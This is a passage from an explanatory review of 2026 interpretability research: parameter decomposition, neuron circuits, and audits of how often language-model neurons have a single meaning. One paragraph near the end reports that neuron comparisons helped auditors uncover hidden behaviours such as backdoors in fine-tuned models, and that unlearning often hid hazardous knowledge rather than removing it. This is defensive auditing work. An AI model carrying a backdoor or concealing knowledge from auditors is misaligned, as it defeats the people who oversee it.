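where Kurt(v) is the kurtosis of v's token scores and λ sets how much it counts. The cosine term keeps v from drifting to a direction unrelated to the neuron. The method then hides the tokens that v affects most and starts again, 50 times for each weight vector in the main experiments.

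Avrahamy and colleagues tested the directions on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote a description of each direction and then wrote new text to match the description. Between 46% and 71% of the descriptions led to text that activated the neuron more than neutral text did, compared with 33% to 49% for descriptions of autoencoder units aligned with the same neuron. Removing a direction from the neuron's input weights nearly eliminated its activation on the inputs assigned to that direction and left other inputs almost unchanged. Part of this result follows from the set-up, because the researchers assigned each input to the direction it matched best.

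The number of directions ROTATE finds doesn't measure how many jobs a neuron has, because the researchers choose how many times to repeat the search. A neuron also writes its whole output vector whenever it fires, so all the directions appear together. ROTATE depends on a match between weights and tokens, which is weaker in early layers, and a concept that doesn't favour particular tokens would be hard to find. Its main strength is that the search doesn't depend on a dataset. In 63% to 69% of comparisons on inputs that activated a neuron only moderately, a judge preferred descriptions based on ROTATE to those based on the strongest activations.

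### Uniqueness, simplicity and scale

If parameter decomposition finds a network's actual mechanisms, different runs should find the same ones. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the four-block model with two different seeds, the closest-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the directions they write to and 0.51 for the directions they read from. The GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier seemed to agree more closely across seeds. The models and measures differ, but the comparison gives no reason to think subcomponents are more stable than dictionary units.

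Some of this variation is harmless. If a network always uses two subcomponents together, only their sum matters, and it can be divided in infinitely many ways. In the small matrix, both splits would be equally good if every input needed both components. The decomposition also depends on the choice of data. The two import prompts use 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition of the four-block model, but the targeted method described the same computation with 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the targeted method merges subcomponents that always occur together in the chosen text. The number of parts a behaviour uses therefore depends as much on the decomposition as on the network.

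*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tries to narrow the choice by tying each component to a feature in the activations. A single sparse code has to rebuild the activations and determine which components are active, and the active components have to reproduce the weight matrix's output directly. In a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a judge found the odd one out for 62% of these components, but for 20% of those from the adversarial method, which is no better than guessing.

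This is a serious warning about applying the adversarial method to larger models, although Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and the method's developers might have tuned it better. Cao and colleagues' own method, which they show includes transcoders as a special case, doesn't require the components to add up to the weights or to be removable in any combination. Its components may be easier to read, but those requirements were supposed to tie a decomposition to the network's own computation.

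Researchers still have to choose how to measure simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that rank and frequency are only stand-ins for how simple a computation is, and that nobody has a general measure. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes choosing the explanation with the shortest total description, but notes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so fit human readers poorly. The shortest description of a network might still be one that people can't follow.

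Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, calls parameters a model's "source code", but researchers have so far decomposed only a small share of them in large models. As of July 2026, the four-block transformer was the largest language model with a full decomposition. The targeted method has reached 85 million parameters, and Cao and colleagues studied a single matrix in a model with 8 billion. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing frontier models would require scaling up by several more orders of magnitude, and nobody knows the true mechanisms of such a model well enough to check a decomposition against them.

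## How mixed the neurons of current language models are

Dictionaries and weight decompositions both replace a network's neurons with parts learned through separate training. This extra training is worth doing only if the neurons are too mixed to study directly. In 2026, several groups tested whether they are, and most concluded that the neurons of current language models are easier to use than researchers had thought.

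The studies are hard to combine because some measured how many neurons it takes to account for a model's behaviour, while others measured whether individual neurons have clear meanings. A behaviour may involve only a few neurons whose individual meanings nobody can identify, or thousands of neurons that include some with clear meanings.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers who wanted a short explanation of a behaviour often preferred dictionary units, because neuron-based explanations seemed to need far more parts. Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford University, argue that two choices of method caused most of this gap.

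Their main evidence comes from the test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B described earlier. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that account for the model's choice of verb, by ranking the units on 300 pairs of sentences and testing the highest-ranked ones on 40 other pairs. Besides faithfulness, they checked whether the preference for the right verb disappears when the circuit itself is at its average values. They measure how much of the preference remains with

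Completeness = (m(N without C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The redundant pair min(1, h₁ + h₂) shows why a circuit has to pass both tests. A circuit of neuron 1 alone has a faithfulness of 1, since it can produce the whole output. But its completeness is also 1, because neuron 2 can produce the whole output without it.

One of the two choices was what to count as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output. Using the MLP's activations instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller and left neurons only somewhat behind dictionary units.

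The other choice was the attribution method. Integrated gradients are noisy in deep models, and Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes to compute them. RelP needs only one, and it keeps credit from growing as it passes through gates. The gated neuron from the first section, with readings of 2 and 3, has an activation of 5.28. Multiplying each reading by its ordinary gradient gives 6.5 for the gate reading and 5.3 for the other, which add up to more than twice the activation. RelP treats the curved part of the gate as a constant and halves the credit wherever two signals multiply. Each reading then gets 2.64, and the two add up to the activation.

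With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the model's behaviour. Neuron circuits were then about as small and as faithful as circuits made of dictionary units. The comparison was fair to the dictionaries, since their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. But it used only one public collection of autoencoders for Llama, so a better dictionary might still outperform neurons. Results on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

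The 200 units may represent fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units. The count also excludes the attention blocks that move information from the subject to the verb, because the circuits cover only the MLPs.

Nobody had to judge what any of these neurons meant. In the code that stores three features in two dimensions, a circuit of two neurons is perfectly faithful and complete, although both neurons are mixed. A small circuit therefore shows that neurons are a practical unit for attribution, not that each has one meaning. Arora and colleagues do give some evidence about meaning, using two-step questions such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons carried out particular steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer.

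In an exploratory project of roughly 20 hours on Gemma-2-2B, described in the LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall*, neurons with a causal effect on the model's answer were easier to interpret than the average neuron. The author concluded that finding the causally important neurons can partly substitute for a learned dictionary. If such neurons are easier to interpret in other models and tasks too, someone who examines only the neurons in a circuit will think the rest are clearer than they are. Estimating how many neurons are mixed requires a random sample.

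### From 1.7% to about 90%

Cammarata and his colleagues made the best-known estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba. They estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters.

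In smaller sets that he examined more closely, looking at strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%. This figure presumably includes neurons with two related jobs, and it matches the sum of the first two categories above. It is therefore better evidence that a neuron's meanings are usually related than that a neuron usually has only one.

The result also depends on whether one counts neurons or poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. If 90% of poles have one main job, and this is independent for a neuron's two poles, then both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs, one for each sign. This is no problem for a researcher who always records the sign of the activation, but the audit did not find that 90% of neurons have one job.

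News coverage contrasted the 90% with a figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so this is about 5,200 of them. The two percentages differ in almost every respect:

| | 2023 project | 2026 re-audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
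| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Standard | A description predicts the activation on each token | One main meaning | One main job, with offshoots allowed |
| Judge | A language model, scored by a formula | Cammarata, with current AI tools | Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% of a random 500 | About 90% |

According to EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, the 2023 scoring method had a language model use a description of a neuron to predict its activation on every token in a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This can penalise a description for small errors in position. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token out of ten and 0 on the others. If the language model predicts this pattern one token too late, the correlation is −0.11, which is worse than guessing the same value everywhere.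 A person reading the same passage could reasonably say that the description was right and that the neuron serves one purpose.

thezvi, who surveyed the reactions to the essay, makes the same general point when he denies that there was an "apples-to-apples" jump from 1.7% to 90%. The re-audit is a better comparison because it keeps the model fixed. As Hindustan Times reports, Cammarata took a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70% of them have just one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance accounts for an error of only about four percentage points either way.

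GPT-2 XL didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both, rather than a cleaner network. Scoring the new descriptions with the old formula could separate the two causes. If the scores stayed low, most of the rise would come from the standard. The further rise from 70% to 90% could come from a cleaner model or from counting poles instead of neurons.

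The other early result that Cammarata cites also isn't a good baseline for a large model judged with AI agents in 2026, because it comes from a person rating a tiny one-layer model in 2023. The median neuron in that model, from Bricken and colleagues, scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

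It is hard to check a judgement that a neuron has one job, but a description of the neuron can be tested on new text. Tigges and colleagues tested such descriptions for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it, and a separate judge model then had to use the description in several tasks.

In the detection task, the judge decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. But strong activations are rare, so most of the judge's predictions that a neuron will fire could still be wrong on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge would pick 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but also 495 others, so only 16% of its picks would be right.

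Random text also makes it easy for a vague description to pass. In an example from EleutherAI, a neuron fires on the word "stop" only after "don't", but its description just says "stop". A judge using this description to detect which passages activate the neuron would do very well, because random passages seldom contain the word. It would fail only on passages that contain "stop" in some other context. A good score against random text therefore shows that a description is roughly right, but not that it is precise.

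In simulation, a more demanding test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token in the range where it is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and measured how much of the damage the simulated activations repaired. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair would undo 0.008 of this, the simulated activations undo about 0.006. Unlike a plain correlation, this test weights errors by how much they affect the model's predictions.

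The judge also wrote text intended to activate each neuron, and this text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions do more than fit old examples in hindsight. But the test covers only one way of activating each neuron, so a description of a neuron's common meaning can pass even if it misses a rare one. Inputs that push a neuron beyond its natural range can also mislead. For example, feature visualization added whiskers to images for a neuron that Cammarata interprets as detecting a V shape.

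Tigges and colleagues also counted each neuron's modes, the groups of activations that the network produces and uses in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important causally than the others. The rest had only a few important modes.

This analysis included random directions as a control. The control is important because people can find patterns even in random directions, as the annotators in the BERT study did. If random mixtures of Qwen's neurons also had only a few modes, the small number would reflect the counting method more than the neurons. A similar control would be useful for the audits of GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, where judges could assess a mixture of real poles and random directions without knowing which was which.

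### How many neurons one prediction uses

In the test described earlier, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, and the loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2, that is an increase of 0.058, which means the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on a typical prediction.

Losses in some abilities may be larger than that average. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where both of a gated neuron's readings are negative. These activations are usually small, so a rule that keeps only the strongest neurons would tend to remove them.

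Their figure of 320 comes from one model and leaves out the shared expert, a part that is always on and that they did not sparsify. On 28 November, inneratom-ai published a wider measurement on LessWrong, but it has not been peer reviewed. It covers 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons the model has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

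Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs on each token still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in all four dense families:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
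| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues found. That circuit has to preserve only the choice between two forms of a verb, with all other neurons set to their average values. In the test by inneratom-ai, the remaining neurons have to preserve the model's entire prediction on every kind of text, with the others set to zero.

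They don't contradict Cammarata's 90% either, because a neuron can be necessary on many tokens and still serve only one purpose. But they matter to anyone who hopes to explain a whole prediction. If 3% of the 286,000 neurons were as unclear as the unexplained poles in Qwen3-32B, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would be active on every token. If the percentage stays the same as models grow, the number of unexplained neurons will grow too.

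Part of the rise may come from the way inneratom-ai set the limit. Larger models have lower losses, so 2.9% of the loss is a smaller absolute amount for them. The limit allows an increase of 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3 but only 0.058 for a large one with a loss of 2, so the large model has to keep more of its neurons. Repeating the measurement with the same absolute increase in loss for every model would show how much this matters.

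The post's criticism of the Qwen result seems more solid. Under Tigges and colleagues' rule, the model keeps 7.8% of the expert neurons alone, but about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together instead, 12% are enough, which is still a small share but less striking than the original figure.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more specialized than they are. A router decides which experts process each token, so a neuron in one expert processes only the tokens routed to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the text. The post does not report this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice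 of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the effect could be weaker there. It also couldn't explain Cammarata's result for Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

### What neurons write

The studies so far mostly begin with the text that activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic (Shone through its Fellows Program), instead looked mainly at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

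By this standard, the neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel has one meaning and is not mixed. Attribution still isn't simple, because several facts share the neuron. An engineer who deleted it to remove the model's knowledge of password crackers might also weaken its knowledge of the Gospels.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Researchers had doubted this because a model seems to represent the same concept differently in different layers. If the finding holds, researchers can compare the outputs of neurons in distant layers without a separate translation for each pair of layers.

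They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that each fact is spread across many neurons but still readable, and that models recall it through several interpretable paths. For the John the Ripper example, one path might go through passwords, another through hacking tools, and a third through the name itself. Someone could understand every neuron in one path and still be wrong to call that path responsible, because the others might produce the answer without it. This is the redundancy problem from the section on attribution, and it can arise whether or not neurons are mixed.

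Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether the neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and what they write. Without further training, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similarly, in the earlier comparisons between probes and dictionary units, probes usually did better when labels for the property were available.

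The neurons did better at changing behaviour, as adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors. The neurons also helped show that most of the methods tested for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor only has to find some neurons that are clear enough to reveal what changed, so these uses don't require every neuron to have one meaning.

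### How much the audits change

People outside interpretability praised Cammarata's essay most. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul, who noticed that many of the enthusiasts at OpenAI did not work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers were calling the essay "fine". One of those researchers was Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders.

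Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thinks the essay doesn't change the big picture much, IBTimes UK reports. Besides objecting that the standard for saying a neuron has one meaning is too loose, he argues, according to Head Topics, that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Descriptions of individual neurons don't explain those connections. Even a complete list of what each neuron detects would not show which ones caused a given answer or how attention moved information between them.

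Cammarata partly agrees, since the essay also proposes studying circuits, but he expects the task to get easier as it goes on. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece placed limits where the others can go. He adds that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. He calls the strongest version of this, that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability requires, highly speculative.

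Nanda's worry about completeness is hard to answer with an average. Suppose a behaviour depends on ten neurons, and each neuron's description has a 90% chance of including the neuron's role in that behaviour. If these chances are independent, all ten descriptions include the relevant role only 35% of the time. Even at 97% each, at least one description would miss it in about a quarter of cases. Such omissions matter a lot to someone who has to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour, though they may not matter much to someone who wants a general idea of how a model does arithmetic.

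A short description can leave out at least these things:

- The weak activations, which have little effect on the average loss but could decide a rare case.
- Rare modes, such as the "Tornado" mode of the Colorado neuron.
- The exact strength of the activation. This probably accounts for some of the repairable damage that the simulated activations failed to undo.
- What the neuron does in combination with others, which may differ from what it does alone.

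Some of these gaps would shrink if descriptions were longer. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats a neuron's strongest activations as a mixture of K groups, one for each concept, and writes a separate explanation for each group. A neuron with one meaning has K = 1. The method avoids forcing a single label on a neuron with two clear meanings, but it covers only strong activations, and someone still has to decide how different two groups must be to count separately.

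Goodfire, which employs Cammarata and published the companion paper, has a commercial interest in these results because it sells interpretability tools and benefits from evidence that people can understand and edit large models. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February and that it planned to use the new money partly for its core product. That interest doesn't specifically favour neurons, however, since Goodfire is also behind much of the work on splitting weights into components.

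Two studies from outside Goodfire, one by Arora and colleagues and one by Shone and Dunlap, also suggest that neurons are useful units, but neither repeated the audit behind the 90% figure. A labelling study announced by inneratom-ai will test that figure. It would be most informative if it used randomly chosen poles, a written rule for when two meanings count as one, and judges who don't know whether they are looking at a real neuron.
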